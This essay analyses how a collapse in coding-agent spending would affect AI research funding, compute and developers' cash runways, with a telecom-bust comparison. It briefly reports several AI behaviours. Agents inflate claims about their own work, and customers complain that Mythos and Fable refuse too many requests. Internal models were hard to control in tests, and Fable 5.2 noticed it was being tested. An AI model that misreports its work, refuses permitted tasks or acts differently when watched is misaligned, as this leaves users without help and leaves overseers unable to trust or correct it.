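Newer models that probably knew the human method still fell short. GPT-6 Astra scored best by partly rebuilding the method without crediting it. Fable 5.1 tried to build it but stopped after several failed experiments. The models therefore had trouble both thinking of a good idea and carrying it out.

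*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reaches a similar conclusion from two case studies. Agents did all the engineering for two unpublished research papers, but the papers' authors rejected the results.

These findings are compatible with METR's. METR measured how fast Anthropic's staff improve models with AI, and also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own. An agent with no good ideas can still save a researcher weeks of programming, although the researcher loses some of that time checking the agent's inflated claims. Epoch AI tested only one research problem, and it used public models, which are weaker than the ones Anthropic's researchers use.

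The evidence for the first premise is therefore fairly good at Anthropic and much thinner at other developers. According to the forecasting company FutureSearch, Google DeepMind reports that Gemini 4 Argon has not reached its thresholds for automating and accelerating research. Google's thresholds may be stricter than Anthropic's, so this doesn't show that Google gets less help from AI.

### Would a developer give up sales?

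A rough calculation suggests that Anthropic's own use of coding agents was worth about as much to it as coding sales in the first half of 2026. If research ran at twice its old pace and AI supplied 80% of the gain, then without AI the pace would have been 1.2 times the old one, and the same progress would have taken two-thirds longer. On a research budget of $9.7 billion, the extra time would have cost about $6.5 billion. If coding made up half of revenue, coding sales left Anthropic about $6.9 billion after the cost of serving customers.

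The $6.5 billion figure is probably too high for those months, since AI's contribution was still growing. But it excludes the value of a lead over rivals, which could be far larger.

Once a developer such as Anthropic has trained an agent for its own researchers, selling the same agent to programmers adds little cost beyond running and supporting it. The developer would therefore have good reason to keep building agents for internal use if sales disappeared, but internal use gives it little reason to stop selling them. The main exception is when customers use chips that researchers need.

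### Customers and researchers compete for chips

Suppose a developer takes a dollar's worth of chips from its researchers and uses them to serve customers. Let s be the revenue those chips bring in, and q the price of replacement chips relative to the price under its existing contracts. The developer can use that revenue to rent s/q dollars' worth of chips. If s is greater than q, serving customers eventually gives researchers more computing power.

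The table shows s/q for two values of s. A gross margin of 50% means $2 of revenue per dollar of serving costs, and Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 imply about $6.80.

| Revenue per dollar of serving | Replacement at the same price | At twice the price | At three times the price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $2.00 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| $6.80 | 6.8 | 3.4 | 2.3 |

In most of these cases, sales help research. But they hurt it if replacement chips are very expensive, or if there are none to rent for months and researchers have to wait while the developer accumulates cash.

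Anthropic was probably shorter of chips than of money in 2026. It held more than $130 billion in unspent cash in the autumn, yet it paid far more than its usual price for $5 billion of short-term compute. Google, which makes its own AI chips, was also renting capacity from SpaceX.

The cash is not conclusive evidence, because Anthropic will need much of it for payments it has already promised. It is also unclear why Anthropic didn't rent even more chips. Suppliers may have had none left, or the company may have judged that extra experiments weren't worth the price, which would mean its researchers could use more chips but didn't urgently need them. No published figures show how Anthropic divided its chips between research and customers from month to month.

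OpenAI held a similar amount of cash, but it was spending more than it took in, and its sales had stopped growing by November. Chips were probably less scarce at OpenAI by the end of the year, at least for serving customers.

A lack of money and a lack of chips are also hard to separate over longer periods. Developers have to reserve data centers far ahead, so a chip shortage in 2026 partly reflects how much they could afford, or dared, to order in 2024 and 2025. More money would have bought Anthropic little extra research in the summer of 2026, but it could buy a great deal by 2028.

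While chips are scarce, a fall in sales could therefore speed up research. The table applies Cotra's simple model to the extreme case where a developer moves all its serving chips to experiments and labor stays constant. The row for OpenAI uses Epoch AI's estimate that OpenAI split its compute evenly.

| Developer and period | Research compute, $ billions | Serving compute, $ billions | Increase in research compute | Faster progress in algorithms |
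| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 4.1 | 2.7 | 66% | 29% |
| Anthropic, January–June 2026 | about 6.5 | about 2.4 | 37% | 17% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | half | half | 100% | 41% |

If coding customers used half of Anthropic's serving compute in early 2026, losing only those customers would free enough to raise research compute by 18% and speed up progress in algorithms by about 9%. Some of the freed chips might be poorly suited to large training runs, though researchers could still run agents on them. The gain is much smaller than the doubling METR estimated, and it lasts only as long as the developer can pay for chips that no longer bring in revenue.

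### Keeping new models inside the company

Developers already keep some strong models to themselves. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an unreleased "Model 2", which its staff used heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company had no plans to release it and called it one of many exploratory versions it trains as part of normal research. So Anthropic finds it worthwhile to run models it doesn't sell, though sales of other models helped to pay for them.

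Developers have also limited access to some new models. In April, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public until it had safeguards against misuse for hacking, and OpenAI planned to give a similar model to only a few companies (Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026)).

By November, employees at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use only, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). The report is based on more than two dozen sources, who said that the companies' best internal models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been hard to control in tests.

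The debate is only weak evidence that developers would give up sales for research. The employees' motive was safety, and some of them wanted to stop training new models entirely, which would end the research too. Several feared that executives would choose profits. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", but said the company might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company. OpenAI said that its new safety requirements could slow releases.

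In August OpenAI slowed the release of Astra because of possible critical cybersecurity risks (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026)), but it later resumed sales, and by autumn customers were using and praising the model.

### Who would pay, and what the developer would stop learning

A developer that released nothing new could still sell its older models for a while. If Anthropic did this and its sales halved every six months from a run rate of $80 billion, it would take in about $54 billion over two years. Its compute and other commitments would cost roughly $188 billion over that period, and staff and other expenses would add $45 billion at the third-quarter rate. The roughly $250 billion that Anthropic held after its November share sale would cover the gap of about $179 billion and last about another six months.

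The halving is a guess, since no leading developer has tried this. Sales would fall faster if rivals kept releasing better models, and more slowly if all developers held back together. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic does not intend to slow frontier development on its own.

Anthropic could therefore pay for about two years of internal development itself, though mostly with money it raised after its coding sales grew rapidly. A smaller developer without such a reserve would need investors willing to wait for a return, and the laboratories without sales have so far raised much less than frontier research costs. Google could use its advertising revenue, so the third premise is more plausible for Google than for a company that sells only AI.

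Internal models could also earn money indirectly. Mills describes a proposal for companies to keep their most capable models in-house and let outsiders benefit through products for business, science and mathematics. A mathematical proof brings in no revenue, but a new drug or a better chip design might. Companies would still need customers for such products, though they might not be the businesses that now buy coding agents.

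A developer would also learn less about how its agents fail. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), Anthropic tried to relax some of its safeguards after customers complained about how often Mythos and Fable refused requests. Those complaints were useful feedback, although they also show customers pressing for fewer restrictions. Anthropic's own staff might have taken longer to notice the problem because they use the models for a narrower range of work.

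The loss would be smaller for AI research itself, since a developer's own researchers are probably the best judges of whether an agent helps them. A company that kept its agents internal would get less help making them reliable for a hospital or a bank, but it could keep making them better at building AI.

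## What a collapse in coding spending would change

Developers have a reason to keep building coding agents for their own use, but customers still pay for much of the work. If customers spent far less, the damage would depend on why. A "collapse" can mean any of four events, each of which would leave developers with a different amount of money and number of idle chips.

### Four events that could look alike

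| Event | Coding revenue | Does it free chips for research? | Who loses most |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Businesses use agents less | Falls at every developer | Yes | Developers that sell mainly to programmers, and later their suppliers |
| Prices fall while use holds | Falls at every developer | No | Developers with large fixed costs |
| Customers switch | Falls at the developer they leave | Only at that developer | That developer |
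| Investors withdraw while sales hold | Stays the same | No | Developers that spend more than they earn |

A fall in prices hurts research more than a fall in use that cuts revenue by the same amount. Suppose programmers pay an AI developer $10 billion a year, and it serves them with chips it has already agreed to pay for. If they halve their use, the developer loses $5 billion, but its researchers gain half of those chips. If the price halves instead, the developer still loses $5 billion, but customers keep using all the chips. Cheaper agents may also attract more use, which would recover some of the revenue but leave fewer chips for researchers. Developers bill by the token, a small piece of text that a model reads or writes, and Kahn notes that Anthropic's prospectus lists lower token prices as a risk to the company.

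When customers switch from Anthropic to OpenAI, the money available for frontier research stays about the same. But if they switch to an open model, they run it themselves or pay a company that only runs it, and their money no longer funds frontier research. 张's *从"Token竞赛"到"Token节流"* reports that Microsoft has tested open models as replacements for Anthropic's in Copilot Cowork, its agent for office work.

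If investors withdrew, Anthropic could pay its current costs from sales. OpenAI's sales cover less than half of its costs, and Safe Superintelligence is funded only by investors. A price war could also frighten investors, so several of these events might happen together.

### Signs of restraint in 2026

Early in 2026 some companies ranked their employees by how much AI they used, but by June many were trying to spend less on it. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Meta, Uber and AT&T were capping employees' use of AI and that Amazon had scrapped its ranking.

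Uber had spent its 2026 budget for AI coding by April. It then limited each employee to $1,500 a month per tool, according to 张, who also reports limits at Walmart. Companies' bills had tripled even though token prices were falling, because agents call a model so many times during a task. *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* (Landymore, 2026) reports that one employee at an unnamed business ran up a bill of more than $150,000 in a month. A senior Uber executive said that the productivity gains were not clear enough to justify the cost. That complaint is more worrying for investors than the spending limits, because it casts doubt on the product's value.

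A cap as high as Uber's $1,500 a month would affect only the heaviest users. Anthropic's *Manage costs effectively*, a guide to Claude Code, puts the average cost at $150 to $250 per programmer per month and says 90% of users stay below $30 per active day, or about $600 in a month with 20 working days. But the heaviest users can matter a great deal. The businesses that use AI most intensively spend about $7,500 per employee per month, according to figures from the payments company Ramp that Landymore cites. If all of that went to one tool, Uber's cap would cut it by 80%. No AI developer has published how much of its revenue comes from such customers.

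The consulting company Accenture appeared to go much further in October. Cox (2026), in *Accenture Tells Employees They Can Now Spend Only $29 on Claude*, reported that the company had set a monthly limit of $29 and that some people there had been spending as much as $1,000. Accenture denied that the limit was firm. Waterschoot (2026), in *AI is getting the travel-policy treatment*, explains that employees can charge anything above $29 to a project's budget if they get approval. Having to justify the cost may reduce use without forbidding it.

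Some businesses are saving money by changing models. According to 张, executives at the software companies Palantir and Box said more customers wanted to move simple tasks to cheaper or open models. Forrester advised buyers to resist long contracts and consider using several models, which would make it easier to leave any one developer. But the data company Databricks told its engineers that they had no limit.

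Anthropic's growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, the first full quarter after the caps. The timing is consistent with the caps having slowed growth, but revenue still rose by $5.4 billion, more than Anthropic's total revenue in the first quarter. Besides the unpopular models, Mowshowitz mentions concerns about how Fable retains customers' data and a seasonal dip in use as possible causes. Price cuts and discounts also explain a little of the slowdown. Without the $600 million lost to them, revenue would have grown by about 52%.

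OpenAI's revenue grew by almost half in the same quarter, so the two companies together earned about 48% more than in the previous quarter. The caps may have slowed that growth but did not stop it. OpenAI's flat sales in October and November are more worrying, because insiders attributed them to customers who had stopped increasing their spending.

Cuts by a few large customers could still noticeably reduce Anthropic's revenue. Its five largest customers supplied 21% of third-quarter revenue, so if all five halved their purchases, revenue would fall by about a tenth.

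All of these companies said they cut back because of cost. None of the reports describes a business that bought fewer agents because it didn't trust them to work unsupervised, so there is little evidence from 2026 of how much such distrust could reduce spending.

### If Anthropic lost half of its coding sales

A simple scenario shows how long Anthropic could continue after a real collapse. In this scenario, coding makes up half of the company's revenue, which ran at $67.8 billion a year in the third quarter. Coding sales then fall by half and never recover, while other sales stay flat. Anthropic loses $17 billion a year, or a quarter of its revenue. The loss would be about $10 billion if coding's share is 30%, and about $24 billion if it is 70%. With a 50% share and the second-quarter revenue rate of $46.2 billion a year, the loss would be $11.6 billion.

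Anthropic had about $250 billion after its November share sale, or 57% of the $441 billion in payments that Tully found it could not cancel. Those payments are spread over many years. Under the later schedule reported by EconoTimes, which covers all of Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments, $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027 and an average of about $117 billion a year from then until the end of 2030.

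The table assumes that Anthropic makes all those payments, spends another $22.5 billion a year on staff and other costs, and raises no new money.

| Coding sales | Yearly revenue, $ billions | Shortfall in the first year, $ billions | Yearly shortfall after that, $ billions | Money runs out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unchanged | 68 | 25 | 72 | Late 2030 |
| Halved | 51 | 42 | 89 | Early 2030 |
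| Gone | 34 | 59 | 106 | Mid-2029 |

If Anthropic lost half of its coding sales, it would run out of money about nine months sooner. Even with no coding sales, it could pay its bills for almost three years. Its spending commitments are the larger problem, because without growth it would run out of money by the end of 2030 even if every coding customer stayed.

The scenario is harsh because any management would make cuts if its savings were disappearing over three years, and sales other than coding would probably grow. But the table understates spending by leaving out the Google chips that Anthropic plans to buy for 2028 to 2031. It also spreads the later payments evenly, although they could come earlier or later depending on when suppliers finish their data centers.

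### What new shares would raise

Anthropic could also sell more shares, but for much less than in November. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, selling 5% of the company raises $75 billion. The table shows what happens if revenue falls by a quarter, first at the same multiple of revenue and then at half that multiple.

| Situation | Valuation, $ billions | Raised by selling 5%, $ billions | Share of the company needed to raise $75 billion |
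| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2026 | 1,500 | 75 | 5% |
| Revenue falls by a quarter | 1,125 | 56 | 6.7% |
| The multiple also halves | 563 | 28 | 13.3% |

In the last case, the same sale raises $47 billion less, almost three times the revenue lost in a year. Anthropic could still raise $75 billion by selling 13% of itself, if it could find enough buyers. Investors might well offer even less, because half the November multiple would still be about nine times sales, roughly double Alphabet's multiple after its shares fell in October.

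In the scenario where Anthropic loses half of its coding sales, its savings last until early 2030. It would not have to accept a bad price immediately, and investors would have about three years to regain confidence. OpenAI might have only one year, because flat sales alone could leave it with about $21 billion at the end of 2027.

The fall in coding sales itself would hurt OpenAI much less. If coding supplies 13% to 19% of its $50 billion revenue run rate, losing half of that coding revenue would cost it $3 billion to $5 billion a year. Investors' reaction could cost it far more, since OpenAI relies on them for most of the spending that customer revenue doesn't cover.

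Anthropic's shares closed at just over $97 on their first day, 17% above the offering price, while American stock indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). This suggests that a general fall in share prices need not stop Anthropic from raising money from public investors. It is weak evidence of how investors would react to shrinking sales, which Anthropic has not yet had.

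### The order in which the effects would arrive

Most of Anthropic's customers pay by use, so its revenue could drop within weeks. It would probably stop hiring and signing new compute contracts first, since it could do both without anyone else's consent. Meta announced layoffs less than two weeks after its shares plunged in October 2022.

Short-term compute would be the next easy saving. Anthropic spent $5 billion on it in the third quarter, or $20 billion at a yearly rate, more than the $17 billion it loses in the scenario. Cutting it would hurt research less if customers had left, because Anthropic would need fewer chips to serve them. If customers had stayed but paid less, Anthropic would still need the chips to serve them, and researchers would have to give up some of theirs.

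Over the following months, the developer would try to renegotiate its long-term contracts. A supplier with a take-or-pay contract doesn't have to agree, but it might prefer smaller payments to a bankrupt tenant. Anthropic could press SpaceX hardest, because it can cancel its SpaceX contracts in 2027. Canceling them would save up to $37 billion a year, more than twice the lost revenue, but Anthropic would also lose the computing power.

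Data center delays could also help, since Anthropic can cancel capacity that Microsoft has not delivered. Sean reports that some of the capacity Microsoft itself rents is behind schedule. Anthropic also has $14.8 billion of unused credit, but lenders often attach conditions to such credit, and a company with falling sales might not meet them.

Compute suppliers could get into financial trouble before their customers do, because they would still owe their own lenders the full amount after agreeing to a lower rent. Large suppliers such as Google could absorb the loss, but smaller compute rental companies might fail.

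Research budgets would probably shrink only after the developer had made easier cuts. A developer that wants to release its next model on time will tend to cancel the experiments that would take longest to produce results. Customers might therefore see no difference for a year, while the models planned for the year after became weaker.

Low share prices would also attract buyers. SpaceX has shown with Cursor that a company can buy a maker of coding tools without spending cash, and small companies that depend on one developer's models would have few alternatives to selling. Anthropic would be much harder to buy. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by Anthropic's founders has 50.1% of the votes on most matters. An independent trust can choose a majority of the directors. A buyer would need to persuade the founders and probably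 the directors chosen by the trust.

If coding spending collapsed, leadership would tend to move to developers with other sources of profit, above all Google, which can fund research from advertising. The time the field lost would depend on how far ahead the previous leader had been. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Anthropic's best unreleased model scored 186.3 in November on AECI, Anthropic's index of model capability, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4.

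Anthropic's best internal scores rose by 10.5 points between August and November. At that pace, GPT-6.2 Astra was about three months behind. Scores for Anthropic's released models rose by 9.5 points between June and November, and at that slower pace the gap would be about five months. So if Anthropic had stopped all research in November, OpenAI would probably have reached the same level by the spring of 2027.

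The true gap may be smaller, because OpenAI also has a stronger unreleased model, and Anthropic tested Claude with its best internal settings but OpenAI's models with public ones. The estimate assumes that OpenAI keeps its own pace, which is reasonable if customers switched from Anthropic to OpenAI, but less so if they stopped buying coding agents from anyone.

### How much a smaller budget would slow progress

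Developers need less computing power for a single training run than many outsiders had thought. In December, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by Anthropic's chief science officer (Kaplan, 2026), presented internal data on how the company's models had improved. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Kaplan credits rapid progress in algorithms.

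A run of 10²⁶ operations would cost roughly $140 million. This assumes an AI chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about what an older Nvidia H100 can do, and rents for $2 an hour. The run would then take about 70 million chip-hours. Anthropic spent nearly 50 times as much on research compute in the first half of 2026, so a developer that had lost most of its customers could still afford the run.

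The largest models may cost more. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, points out that "most" does not rule out Mythos and Fable exceeding 10²⁶ operations. Nesov guesses that the original Fable 5 used three times that amount, which would put its cost at about $420 million, still a small part of the research budget.

So a collapse would mainly threaten the work that makes each training run effective. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it to run experiments, generate training data and do reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from its results.

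Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula that can translate a smaller budget into slower progress:

speed of software progress = labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

Software progress here means better training methods, not larger training runs. The exponents are judgments rather than measurements, but they are close to the equal weights in Cotra's model. The table shows the effect of cutting research compute alone, and of cutting both compute and labor by the same amount.

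| Size of the cut | Speed if only compute falls | Speed if labor falls too | Months needed for a year's progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 95% | 90% | 12.6–13.3 |
| 25% | 88% | 75% | 13.7–16 |
| 50% | 73% | 50% | 16.4–24 |
| 75% | 54% | 25% | 22–48 |

The truth probably lies between the two columns, even for a developer that keeps all its researchers. Much of the labor now comes from AI agents, which also run on chips, so a developer that loses compute has to give up some experiments, some agents, or both.

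In the worst version of the scenario, Anthropic cuts the whole $17 billion from research compute. That would be 59% of the about $29 billion a year it spends there, if research still takes up the same share of its compute as in early 2026. With the same labor, software progress would slow by a third, so a year's progress would take about 18 months. Anthropic has enough savings to avoid most of the cut until 2029.

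In the mildest version, Anthropic uses savings to cover the lost revenue, and a quarter of the chips that serve customers become free as customers leave. Research compute then rises by about 9%, and progress speeds up by 4%. The same loss of revenue could therefore slow research considerably or speed it up slightly, depending on whether use or prices fell and how much cash the developer had.

According to 机器之心, Amodei announced on November 30 that Anthropic would postpone training its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. A 25% cut in research compute that lasted a year would also set software progress back by about six weeks. The two delays are not equivalent, because researchers can keep running experiments while a training run is postponed.

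Money may matter more than the METR assessment implies. METR attributed about 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI. Tadepalli argues that faster researchers give a company a reason to buy more compute for their experiments, and that AI's share drops below half once the extra compute is counted separately. If that is right, a developer that lost its budget would also lose much of the acceleration, however good its agents were.

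Better algorithms can replace some of the money. Ho and colleagues (December 2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, meaning that a given level of capability needs about a sixth as much training compute as it did a year earlier. A developer that can afford only half the planned compute for a model would then have to wait t years, where

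6^t = 2, so t = 0.39 years, or just under five months.

That figure depends on efficiency continuing to improve at the old rate. If the developer relies on its own research and has also halved its research compute, efficiency improves only 3.7-fold a year, and the wait grows to a little over six months. The developer also falls about three months further behind its original plan each year the cut lasts. Copying rivals' published methods would avoid some of this delay, but only while others still fund the research.

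Some algorithms also help less in small training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which a method makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient but makes a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. If that multiplier grew by the same proportion with each doubling of the run's size, halving a run would reduce it by only about 8%. Such algorithms would therefore seriously handicap a laboratory with a thousandth of the leaders' compute, but would only slightly affect a leader that had to halve its budget.

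A smaller budget might also change how developers train their models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet started from almost equally capable base models, yet their AECI scores rose from 130 to 140.5. Kaplan uses this to show that reinforcement learning can add a lot of capability without a better base. He warns that if developers agreed to limit the first stage of training, which produces the base model, they might compensate with heavy reinforcement learning on smaller models. A developer short of money might do the same.

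A collapse in coding spending could slow the development of autonomous agents and, if developers built them on smaller models, also make them less safe. In Anthropic's automated tests, its smallest recent model, Haiku 5.5, received a misalignment score of 3.19 and its largest, Fable 5.2, received 2.67, where lower is better. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested.

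### The telecommunications collapse of 2000 to 2002

The telecommunications industry is a precedent for building expensive capacity before customers have paid for it. American telecom companies cut their capital spending from almost $120 billion in 2000 to less than $60 billion in 2003. Global Crossing, which had laid cables under several oceans, went bankrupt in January 2002 with about $22 billion of assets on its books. WorldCom, with more than $100 billion of assets, went bankrupt that July in what was then the largest bankruptcy in American history.

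People kept using the internet, and traffic roughly doubled each year, but WorldCom's executives had said it was doubling every 100 days, which would be about a twelvefold increase in a year. Companies laid far too much fiber. By common estimates, only a few percent of US long-distance fiber was in use by 2002, and prices for capacity fell steeply. The collapse therefore looked more like a fall in prices than a fall in use, although WorldCom's accounting fraud and the industry's heavy debts made it much worse.

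The networks kept carrying traffic after most of their investors were gone. ST Telemedia, a Singaporean company, bought 61.5% of Global Crossing for $250 million, which valued all its shares at about $400 million. WorldCom came out of bankruptcy as MCI, and Verizon bought it in 2006. The new owners could charge less because they had paid so little for the equipment.

Cheap chips could help AI research in the same way. If the owner of a one-gigawatt data center failed and the next owner could charge 60% less, the yearly rent might fall from about $11 billion to $4.4 billion. The $8 billion that Thinking Machines might have after its next funding round would cover almost two years of rent instead of about nine months. Anthropic would benefit much less, because it has promised to pay the old prices for years. A crash could shift research from the current leaders to newcomers and reduce the total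 by less than the lost revenue would suggest.

But a buyer would have to act quickly. Glass fiber can stay useful for decades, so much of what companies laid in 2000 could still be used once demand caught up. Anthropic's chip leases last only five years because newer chips soon do the same work more cheaply. A data center full of chips from 2026 would be worth much less by 2030, though its building and power connection would keep their value.

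Telecommunications companies had an enormous surplus of capacity by the time they failed, whereas Anthropic was still paying extra for scarce chips in the third quarter of 2026. The shortage could become a surplus before 2030 if suppliers deliver everything they have promised and sales stay flat. Alphabet and Meta also have large profits from advertising, which Global Crossing never had, so a bad investment would be less likely to bankrupt them.

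Research survived less well than the networks. Revenue at Lucent, the telephone equipment maker that owned Bell Labs, fell from about $21 billion in fiscal 2001 to $8.5 billion in 2003. Lucent cut research and development spending almost in proportion, from about $3.5 billion to $1.5 billion, although part of that drop came from selling businesses. Telephone companies could keep using Lucent's existing equipment for years. Programmers could likewise keep using an existing Claude model, but a developer that wants to sell them a better one has to keep paying for research.
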